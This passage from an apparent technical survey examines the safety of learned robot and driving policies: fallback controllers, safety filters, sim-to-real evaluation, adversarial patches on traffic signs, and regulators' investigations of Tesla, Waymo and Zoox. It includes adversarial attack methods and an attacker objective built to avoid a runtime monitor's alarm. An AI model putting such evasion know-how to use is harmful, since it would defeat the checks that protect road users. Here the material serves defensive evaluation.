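This accounting includes only time and resets, and every failed run in the study failed only by running out of time. If a failure could break equipment or injure someone, many more false alarms would be acceptable.

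### Fallback controllers, safety filters and stopping

After an alarm, a simpler controller can take over, for example by keeping a car in its lane at low speed. It doesn't need to perform the task well, and engineers can analyse it more thoroughly than a large network. But it must not depend on whatever caused the alarm, since a lane-keeping program that uses the same blurred camera may fail along with the policy. It must also take over early enough to keep the machine safe. A balance controller that can correct a slight tilt may be useless once the robot is falling.

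A safety filter checks every command without waiting for an alarm. It replaces the policy's action π(o) with the closest safe action:

minimise |a − π(o)|² over actions a that lead to a safe state.

For a car, a state might count as safe if the nearest obstacle is farther away than the distance needed to stop. The filter then leaves the policy's commands alone on an empty road and brakes near an obstacle if the policy doesn't. The filter can work however badly the policy behaves, but it needs correct information about the obstacle. If an attacker hides a car from the lidar, a filter that uses only lidar will let the vehicle drive into it. A collision filter also wouldn't stop a robot arm from putting soup in the basket instead of butter.

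Any warning must leave enough room for the response. If a car travels at speed v, takes t seconds to detect the problem and start braking, and then slows at b, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2b).

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, with t = 0.8 seconds and b = 6 m/s², the car needs 11.1 + 16.1 = 27.2 m to stop. On a wet road with b = 3 m/s², it needs about 43 m at the same speed. At 100 km/h on a dry road, it needs about 86 m. If the car relies on a person who needs 1.25 seconds to react after a detection time of half a second, the stopping distance at 50 km/h on a dry road rises from 27.2 m to about 40 m.

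Stopping can itself be dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 72 km/h brakes hard while another car follows 20 m behind at the same speed. Even if the second car brakes just as hard, it will hit the first if its driver takes more than a second to react. A car that stops on a level crossing could be hit by a train. A drone falls if its motors stop, and a walking robot may fall if it freezes in mid-stride. An arm that stops moving may keep someone's hand trapped, while one that loses power may drop its load.

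The safe response depends on the situation, and might be to pull over, land or lower the load. Attackers can exploit an automatic stop, as when a false wall in the lidar data kept a self-driving vehicle from moving.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence that blocks existing attacks may fail against an attacker who knows about it and searches for new ones. Zhang and colleagues cite work on image recognition in which defences gave a false sense of security. Those defences made the network's gradients less useful to an attacker, but other search methods could still find harmful inputs.

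Most defence research also comes from outside robotics. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 237 papers and classified 115 as work on defences. Of these, 82 concerned computer vision in general and 33 concerned autonomous systems. A defence that protects a classifier on single images may not protect a robot, because an attacker can push the robot off course through many small errors.

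Zhang and colleagues tested their fine-tuning against an adaptive attack, and the 28.6% failure rate comes from patches recomputed against the defended network. However, the attacker kept the same objective, which relies partly on capturing attention, and the defence trains the network to resist that. An attacker with a different objective might do better. The adaptive test also ran only in simulation, since every policy on the real arm faced the same printed patch. They leave adaptive attacks by other teams to future work.

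The evidence for the other defences is weaker. Guo and colleagues report no adaptive attack in their main results. The sensor defences in *Phantom Menace* and *AD²* were not tested against one either. The monitor studies above tested ordinary failures, not deliberate attacks.

An attacker who knows the monitor's score s can include it in the search:

maximise L(π(o + δ)) − λs(o + δ)

where λ sets how much the attacker values avoiding an alarm. Some existing attacks might avoid one signal without this extra term. A patch that makes an arm freeze, like the one by Han and colleagues, could produce nearly identical action chunks, so a monitor that looks only for changing plans would probably miss it.

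## Whether laboratory results carry over to real machines

A robustness test can miss failures that occur on the real machine, or produce failures that the machine would never have. For example, a projected picture that barely affected π0 in simulation made the real arm fail in nine trials out of ten. Conversely, some disturbances that greatly raised a driving network's error on recordings had little visible effect on the road.

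How far a result carries over depends partly on how much of the machine the test included.

| Level | What it includes | Typical test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One trained network | Recorded images or drives | Everything that happens after the network's output |
| Component | A part with one job, such as sign recognition, including the ordinary code around its network | Showing a printed sign to a car and watching its display | Whether the car moves differently |
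| Whole system | Sensors, policy, controller and body in a closed loop | Tasks on a real arm, drives on a test track, or simulations of either | How often the tested conditions occur in use |
| Deployed service | The system with its operators, maintenance, software updates and customers | Records of crashes and other incidents | Dangers that have not yet occurred |

The first and third levels are closer together for a VLA or an end-to-end car than for a modular system, because a single network performs most of the steps from sensor input to action.

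### Comparing simulated and real scores

Researchers check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on a real robot. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) use two measures of agreement in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. The first is the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

where Rᵢ and Sᵢ are the real and simulated success rates of policy i, and R̄ and S̄ are their averages. It equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated.

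The second is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, the tester finds every other policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and takes the largest difference in real-world success among those pairs. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so it rises only slightly when the simulator swaps two policies that perform almost equally well in the real world.

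Here are four invented policies and two simulators:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 35% |
| B | 60% | 35% | 60% |
| C | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Simulator 1 swaps only B and C, which in reality differ by 5 points. Its MMRV is (0 + 5 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.5 points, and r is 0.98. Simulator 2 ranks the best policy, A, below B and C. The largest violations are 25 points for A, 20 for B and 25 for C, so the MMRV is 17.5 points, and r is 0.65.

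Simulator 1 is good for choosing between policies but bad for estimating how often a policy fails. Its success rates are 17.5 points too low on average, and neither measure reflects this. The correlation, r, also depends on which policies the tester picks. Li and colleagues point out that if the policies all perform about equally well, random variation in a few trials can change r drastically.

### From SIMPLER to scanned rooms

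Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot setups, to evaluate policies trained on real data. They adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until replayed commands moved it along nearly the same path as the real arm. They pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the objects and the arm to the real ones.

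On three groups of tasks with one of the robots, SIMPLER's scores for six policies had an average correlation of 0.92 with their real-world scores and an MMRV of 0.056, or 5.6 points. Ranking the same policies by their error on held-out demonstrations gave a correlation of only 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375, which is further evidence that open-loop error predicts closed-loop success poorly. But three of the six policies were snapshots of one model, RT-1, from the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and the end. Including them makes a high correlation easier to get, because almost any usable simulator should be able to distinguish a barely trained policy from a finished one.

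SIMPLER's background is a flat photograph, so it also cannot handle moving cameras, such as the wrist cameras that most recent VLAs use. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit. A user films a room for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into a three-dimensional scene of small coloured discs, which it can render from any angle. A physics engine computes the contacts between the arm and the objects. A new scene takes under an hour to build, including about 20 minutes of human work.

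The study compared simulated and real scores for task progress in six scenes, with 50 simulated and 20 real runs per policy in each. The average correlation was 0.9, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81. However, the experiments list only four policies, and with so few, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would have a correlation above 0.81 about one time in ten. The agreement across six scenes is therefore stronger evidence than the correlation in any one scene, although the same policies appear in all six.

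LIBERO was a much worse predictor. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, but their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good. Jain and colleagues also tried Ctrl-World, a learned video model that predicts the camera images that would follow each action. It often predicted events that would not really happen when the arm touched an object, and it misranked policies, with an MMRV of 0.22. They note that other video models have done better in narrower settings, so the result does not rule out the approach.

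Without further training, the policies' simulated scores in PolaRiS correlated too weakly with their real scores to rank them. Jain and colleagues therefore trained each policy for 1,000 steps on a mixture that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Training for too long reduced the correlation again. The simulator therefore evaluates an altered copy of each policy. This could affect robustness tests, because the extra training may also change how the copy reacts to glare or a moved camera.

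### Real trials in many laboratories

Researchers judge simulators against real trials, but success in one laboratory may not carry over to another. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) address this in *RoboArena* by spreading the trials over seven universities with the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses any scene and task, runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions without knowing which policies they are, and records which did better.

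A common way to turn such comparisons into a ranking gives each policy an ability θ and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

A policy with an ability score 1 higher than another's wins about 73% of the time. This calculation assumes that every comparison is equally informative, but two policies may both fail at a very hard task, which doesn't show which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore also estimate how difficult the tasks are and how well each policy suits them.

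The study made 612 comparisons among seven policies to rank them. To check the method, the researchers also produced a full ranking by running all seven policies on every task, a total of 4,284 episodes. The comparisons gave a ranking closer to the full one than conventional tests did with the same number of episodes.

PolaRiS scores correlated with RoboArena's at 0.98. But Jain and colleagues caution that the PolaRiS scenes cover only a small part of what RoboArena tests, and leave out soft objects and complex contacts. Several researchers worked on both projects, so an independent comparison would be useful. Neither ranking gives a failure rate for a particular kitchen or factory.

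### Agreement when conditions change

A simulator that ranks policies correctly in normal conditions may still predict their performance poorly when conditions change. Li and colleagues tested this for two versions of RT-1, one trained with altered images and one without. They changed the background, lighting, table texture, camera position and surrounding objects, both in SIMPLER and on the real robot.

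The same weaknesses appeared in simulation and on the real robot. Camera position and table texture affected success most, while lighting and extra objects had little effect. New patterned tables reduced success by an average of 25% on the real robot and 24% in simulation, and plain tables in new colours reduced it by 4% and 2%.

They also used SIMPLER to predict a weakness that nobody had tested on the real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the arm's original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of runs with one of the corrected versions. RT-1-X was less sensitive to the colours. When the researchers then covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's. The simulation result also shows how a simulator can exaggerate failures, since a tester who had not corrected the arm's colours would have concluded that Octo-Base could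 not do the task at all.

This is good evidence that a carefully matched simulator can predict the effects of visual changes, but it comes from a few policies handling rigid objects and doesn't cover delayed commands, weak motors or attacks. The main experiments in *PolaRiS* don't cover these either, since they compare policies in ordinary scenes. In the one direct comparison under sensor attacks described earlier, the simulator badly underestimated the damage. A high correlation in normal conditions is therefore not a reason to trust a simulator's estimate of how much performance drops under faults or attacks.

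### Driving policies under attack at real crossings

Testers can attack a policy's inputs while a real car drives down a street, instead of simulating one. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*. They trained policies on recordings from crossings in Ingolstadt, Germany, then ran them live on an Audi Q8 at three crossings. Although the car was moving, the test was open-loop because the policies' outputs never reached its controls.

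The policies take 97 numbers as input, not camera images. These numbers describe the car's motion, its position in the lane, and the ten nearest road users. From them, each policy predicts the car's path over the next 20 time steps. Two policies were trained by behavioural cloning, one with a simple network and one with a transformer. The third used the simple network too, but its training also rewarded paths that a second network could not distinguish from a human driver's.

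The attacker had white-box access and could change each number by up to 0.05, either in a single gradient step or in ten smaller ones. The table gives the range of errors over the three crossings.

| Policy | Final error, no attack | Final error, one step | Final error, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, simple network | Under 0.1 m | 1.9 m | 5.3–8.0 m |
| Cloning, transformer | Under 0.1 m | 1.9 m | 5.4–6.8 m |
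| Cloning with a second network | Under 0.1 m | 1.9–3.0 m | 5.3–8.0 m |

All three policies predicted the path almost perfectly without an attack but failed badly under the stronger attack. Mohan and colleagues conclude that robustness differs markedly with the choice of network and training. Their results provide little support for this conclusion, because each policy had the smallest final error at one of the three crossings under the ten-step attack.

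The attack is also less subtle than a limit of 0.05 suggests, because the same limit applies to quantities in different units. A change of 0.05 shifts the apparent position of a nearby car by only 5 cm. But if lane curvature is in the usual unit, per metre, the same change makes a straight lane look like a bend with a radius of 20 m. The attacker can also alter the entries that mark whether a road user exists, producing values that no working perception system would output.

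The test covers only the model. It assumes that the attacker has already got past the sensors and the perception software, without showing how. Because the policies did not control the car, the test also cannot show whether they would have corrected an 8-metre error in the predicted path or made it worse.

### Why a missed stop sign may not matter

Even a successful attack on perception may not change how a car drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this for stop signs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They printed signs with patches from three earlier attacks, filmed them from the road at 4 to 45 m, and measured how often four object detectors found the signs. They then made a simulated self-driving car miss the sign at the same rates.

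The strongest attack hid the sign in 71.2% of cases on average. But the simulated car stopped every time at 40, 48 and 56 km/h with all five combinations of attack and detector tested.

The average does not show where the misses occurred. The table gives the share of video frames in which the YOLO v2 detector found the sign, without a patch and with the strongest attack.

| Distance | Ordinary sign | Sign with patch |
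|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is the average miss rate over nine distance bands. In five of those bands, all beyond 20 m, the detector couldn't find the ordinary sign either. The patch worked best within 5 m, when the car should already have been braking.

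The car also had a tracker, which keeps a record of a detected object for a while after the detector stops finding it. Baidu's Apollo software, for example, drops an object only after six missed frames in a row. In another test, the detector still found the patched sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m. If misses are independent, as they were in the simulation, the probability of missing six particular frames in a row is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million.

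However, these results depend on the car's settings. At 56 km/h, a car needs about 20 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s² and 36 m if it brakes at 3.4 m/s², so with gentler braking it must detect the sign much earlier. At the gentler rate, one of the old attacks made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of another system, Autoware.

The attacks also failed partly because nobody had designed them for a moving car. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the patches for the distances at which a missed detection would matter, violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. In one case, the share of missed detections rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%, but violations at 56 km/h went from none to 100%. An average over frames can therefore overstate or understate how dangerous an attack is.

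Pedestrians were less well protected. A T-shirt pattern from earlier research, used without any such redesign, led to a collision in about 47% of simulated runs. About half of these collisions occurred with YOLO v2, the weakest detector.

### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, tested the three stop-sign attacks on commercially available cars. The researchers borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from top-selling brands in the United States. Their agreement with the manufacturers prevents them from saying exactly which. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed-limit signs.

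The attackers had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the patches on two public detectors instead. A driver then took each car past the altered sign three times at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have.

The attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and patch, and succeeded every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which mostly transferred their attacks between research models. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car. Attacks on speed-limit signs failed in all 18 combinations, even on that car.

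The cars' memory may explain part of this. The researchers showed each car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, covered it, and waited for up to a minute before driving on. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign and where it stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach. If the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to notice the sign, and the attack hides it in stretch i with probability fᵢ, the chance of hiding it throughout is

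f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m.

An attack with an 80% chance of success on each of four stretches has a 0.8⁴ = 41% chance of succeeding on all four. By a similar calculation, the attack that hid stop signs from YOLO v2 in 56.8% of cases over the last 30 m would succeed only 6.6% of the time against a car with memory.

Memory has the opposite effect when the attacker displays a false sign, because the car has to be fooled only once. If the attack has a 20% chance of working in each of four stretches, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. Wang and colleagues calculate that one earlier method succeeds against unfamiliar detectors an average of 64.2% of the time with false signs and 12.4% with hidden ones. They didn't test false signs on the commercial cars, so the low success rate on those cars can't be applied to this easier attack.

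They call memory only a potential cause, and their results show that it cannot be the whole explanation. All six attacks on stop-sign recognition failed against the car without memory, while a car with memory missed the stop sign twice. The cars may also use detectors that differ too much from the public ones for the patches to transfer.

The test may make the cars look safer than they are on the road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m before a sign at 8 km/h but only about three at 56 km/h, so at the higher speed it has far fewer chances to detect and remember the sign. Each combination was also run only three times, and three failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 63%.

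Earlier researchers had reported successful attacks on commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed speed-limit signs, made without access to the car's software, that consistently fooled a production car in real driving. Wang and colleagues tested three attacks, one of which had also worked on an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but that attack failed on all four of the commercial cars they used. They had to rebuild the attacks because the original code was not public, and they didn't try the 2019 signs. It is unclear whether newer cars resist such attacks better or the earlier successes depended on particular models.

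All of these trials tested sign recognition on its own. A missing icon on the dashboard may make no difference to a driver who has seen the sign, but it could matter in a car that automatically slows or stops for signs. To measure that effect, testers would have to let the car control its own speed as it approaches the altered sign.

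## Recalls, crash rates and required safety tests

Cars in daily use meet conditions that no tester chose, and some of the resulting failures appear in public records. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis. The investigation may lead to a recall. A recall for a software defect usually means a software update, so owners may not need to take their cars to a workshop.

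These records describe what a car did but rarely identify which parts of its software were learned from data, so they are better evidence about the brittleness of whole vehicles than of learned policies.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while a person at the wheel remains responsible. It uses only cameras to detect the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

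NHTSA is investigating whether this monitor works. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impair a camera's view, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact.

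Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but this does not mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

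The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents. Calculating a failure rate would also require the distance that cars drove with FSD on in poor visibility.

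On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility. For two versions of the monitor, it also asked how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or dust, how many alarms were correct or false, and where Tesla set the threshold. These questions make sense only for a trained classifier, so the monitor is very probably a learned component, though NHTSA does not say so outright. NHTSA has not yet established that the monitor has a defect or that a defect caused the crashes.

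Some of NHTSA's questions concern the balance between missed failures and false alarms. The agency asks about every change Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether each change affected how often the system missed a real hazard. It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of a warning about degraded FSD from red to yellow and removed the audible chime. These changes matter because detecting fog in time does little good if the driver overlooks the warning.

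Tesla says FSD handles most driving tasks but drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. The company also said in April 2025 that a new way of using the camera signal, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates loss of vision from glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim.

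The disagreement is about whether drivers could know when the cameras were working poorly, because they can act as a fallback only if they do. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known. It also questions Tesla about public statements that could make drivers less watchful. Tesla said in one that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in another that it can operate in all conditions.

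### A school-bus repair that may not have worked

In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began driving past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Waymo explained the fault in a filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car could stop correctly for a school bus, wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo doesn't specify whether the prediction method was learned, so the case doesn't show that a learned component failed.

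The feature for priority vehicles began causing this behaviour only after Waymo changed a different part of the system, so the update introduced a new fault.

Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. No collisions had occurred. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updated cars were better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes. Some of those passes may therefore have had another cause, which the fix might not have removed.

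An incident on 12 January 2026 had another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

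The remote assistant was supposed to help with an uncertain case but instead turned a correct stop into a violation. A fallback that relies on a person can also fail, and testing only the driving software would miss those failures. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

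Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and the period after the fix lasted almost a year. If a fleet had 20 violations in the 8 weeks before a repair and 25 in the 30 school weeks after it, most of the violations would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had fallen by two thirds. Citations are also an imperfect count, because someone has to record and report the car, and because schools close in summer. It would be better to compare the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car drove on, before and after the fix.

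### Roadworks, floods and smoke

The evidence against Waymo's repair for roadworks is stronger. In April and May 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix missed signs for closed ramps and drove into freeway construction zones, and seven in the San Francisco area drove between cones into closed lanes. The company stopped freeway driving in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

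Neither explanation identifies a learned component. The failures resemble those of driving models at altered roadworks in the Fail2Drive simulations, but they may have a different cause, since Waymo's cars use different software and several kinds of sensors.

Waymo resumed freeway driving later in the year. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo also suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets.

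Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and said the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury. But according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the earlier ones. That action did not stop such errors, though it may have made them rarer.

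Waymo's flood recall involved cars that detected a hazard but did not respond correctly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, slowed down at a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, then drove into the water and was swept away (The Washington Times, 2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explains that on faster roads its cars may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that may be impassable, so better detection alone would not fix the problem. Waymo does not attribute this behaviour to a learned component in its description.

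After the flood, Waymo updated its maps to further restrict driving in bad weather, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction* (2026). This narrows the operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself). Such a restriction can work without changing the driving software, but only where the company knows about the flood before a car arrives.

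Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar problem with smoke. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty cars drove into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas before anyone had closed the road with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away and stopped, and a remote employee then told it to reverse, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. A learned detector may have had too few examples of smoke, or the system may have had no smoke detection at all. The update added smoke detection, which is consistent with either explanation.

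Zoox called the incident the only event of its kind. Its fleet of 105 cars on public roads may have encountered heavy smoke only a few times. Even ten safe encounters in a row after the update would be weak evidence that it worked. A company could get better evidence by creating artificial smoke on a test track, if that smoke affected the sensors in the same way as smoke from a real fire.

### An inquiry that ended with fewer complaints

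NHTSA's investigation of unexpected braking in Tesla cars ended more favourably. The agency opened it in 2022 after 300 reports, and it covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Tesla released software updates early that year. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) says that reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, and that NHTSA closed the case on 2 July 2026. The agency also judged the hazard low, because the cars stayed in their lanes and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

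Such a large fall in complaints suggests that the problem became rarer, though not necessarily by as much, since owners may get used to a fault and stop reporting it, or may use the driver assistance less. The reported reasons for closing the case do not include a finding that a learned component caused the braking.

A car that brakes less often for shadows may also miss more real obstacles. NHTSA asked Tesla about this trade-off in FSD on the same day that it closed the braking case. To judge a repair, a regulator needs the rates of both false braking and missed obstacles, but drivers' complaints about sudden braking measure only the first.

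### Comparing Waymo's crashes with human drivers'

In December 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In November 2026, Potter gave Waymo's figures as 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. NPR also reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

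Serious crashes are so rare that even a precise-looking percentage reduction can be very uncertain. Suppose robotaxis had 2 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20. The reduction is 90%, but the 95% interval for the robotaxis' true average is 0.24 to 7.2 crashes. The reduction could therefore be anywhere from 64% to 99% at the same confidence level, even if the figure of 20 is exact.

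The figure for human drivers is also an estimate. People do not report every minor collision to the police, but robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA, so comparing all crashes can make robotaxis look worse than they are. Serious crashes are less likely to go unreported. But a national average for human drivers includes country roads, old cars and snow, which can make robotaxis in a few warm cities look better than they are. A fair benchmark would use the same streets, times of day and definition of a crash. Separating freeways from surface streets would also help, because Waymo has twice stopped driving on freeways.

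Total crash counts can also mislead. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November 2026. Without each company's mileage, the count does not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than its competitors' cars. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, yet the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

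Crash rates also do not show whether the car could have avoided a collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the child had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph before the impact and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Braking by that much would have cut the energy of the collision to about an eighth. But this was near a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby, so a cautious driver might already have been going more slowly.

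Evidence about deaths takes longer to collect. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA (2025). At that pace, it would reach the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation in early 2027, but those miles would span several software versions.

### How both records can be true

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one rare situation. Waymo's illegal passes of school buses caused no collisions, so none counted in its crash rate. Even if some had injured children, the rate might barely have changed.

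In November 2025, Waymo's cars were averaging 1.5 school-bus violations a week in Austin, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). If a fleet driving two million miles a week had that many violations, and one in 1,000 injured a child, they would add 0.75 injuries per billion miles. Kalra and Paddock put the rate for human drivers at 770 reported injuries per billion miles, so a fleet with 80% fewer would have 154. The school-bus violations would raise this by about half a percent, to 154.75.

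For a child getting off a bus, the average over all miles matters less than the chance that a car fails to stop when it meets a stopped bus. Calculating that chance requires both the number of violations and the number of stopped buses the fleet meets. For example, 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 1% if the fleet met 150 stopped buses a week, but 0.01% if it met 15,000.

Software faults also differ from most human errors because every car in a fleet may share them. When one person misreads a closed lane, the next driver may still notice the cones, but three Waymo cars entered the same closure near Burlingame. If each car's chance of entering were 1% and independent of the others, the chance of three particular cars all entering would be one in a million. Shared software makes such a cluster much more likely, though it also lets one good repair fix every car.

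Comparable rates for other robots would require records of both failures and operating hours. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* (2026) is an entry in a public register of incidents with commercial robots, including robotaxis. Such a register can reveal recurring kinds of failures, but a count of incidents alone cannot show how many hours a warehouse robot typically runs between failures.

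These cases also provide little evidence about security, because the regulators and companies link the failures to poor visibility, roadworks, software changes and a remote assistant's mistake, not to an attacker. A good crash record without attacks does not show how a car would respond to an adversarial patch or a false lidar signal.

### What makers have to show

US regulators have mostly acted after failures on the road. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA plans to change this with competence standards for automated vehicles, which it aims to finish before President Trump's current term ends. California can already set conditions through its permits. Before Waymo's driverless cars return to the state's freeways, the company must provide evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and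 other hazards.

International standards and European law call for more evidence before a product goes on sale. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but UN vehicle regulations are binding in countries that apply them. The table summarises the main documents.

| Document | What it covers | What the maker has to show | Attacks on learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Driver assistance and automated driving | Acceptable risk when nothing is broken but the design has limits, as with a camera in glare | Outside its scope |
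| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | A safety argument backed by evidence about data, training and tests | Left mainly to security standards |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Security of vehicle electronics and software | An analysis of threats, their likely harm and the response to each | Can be included, but no specific test |
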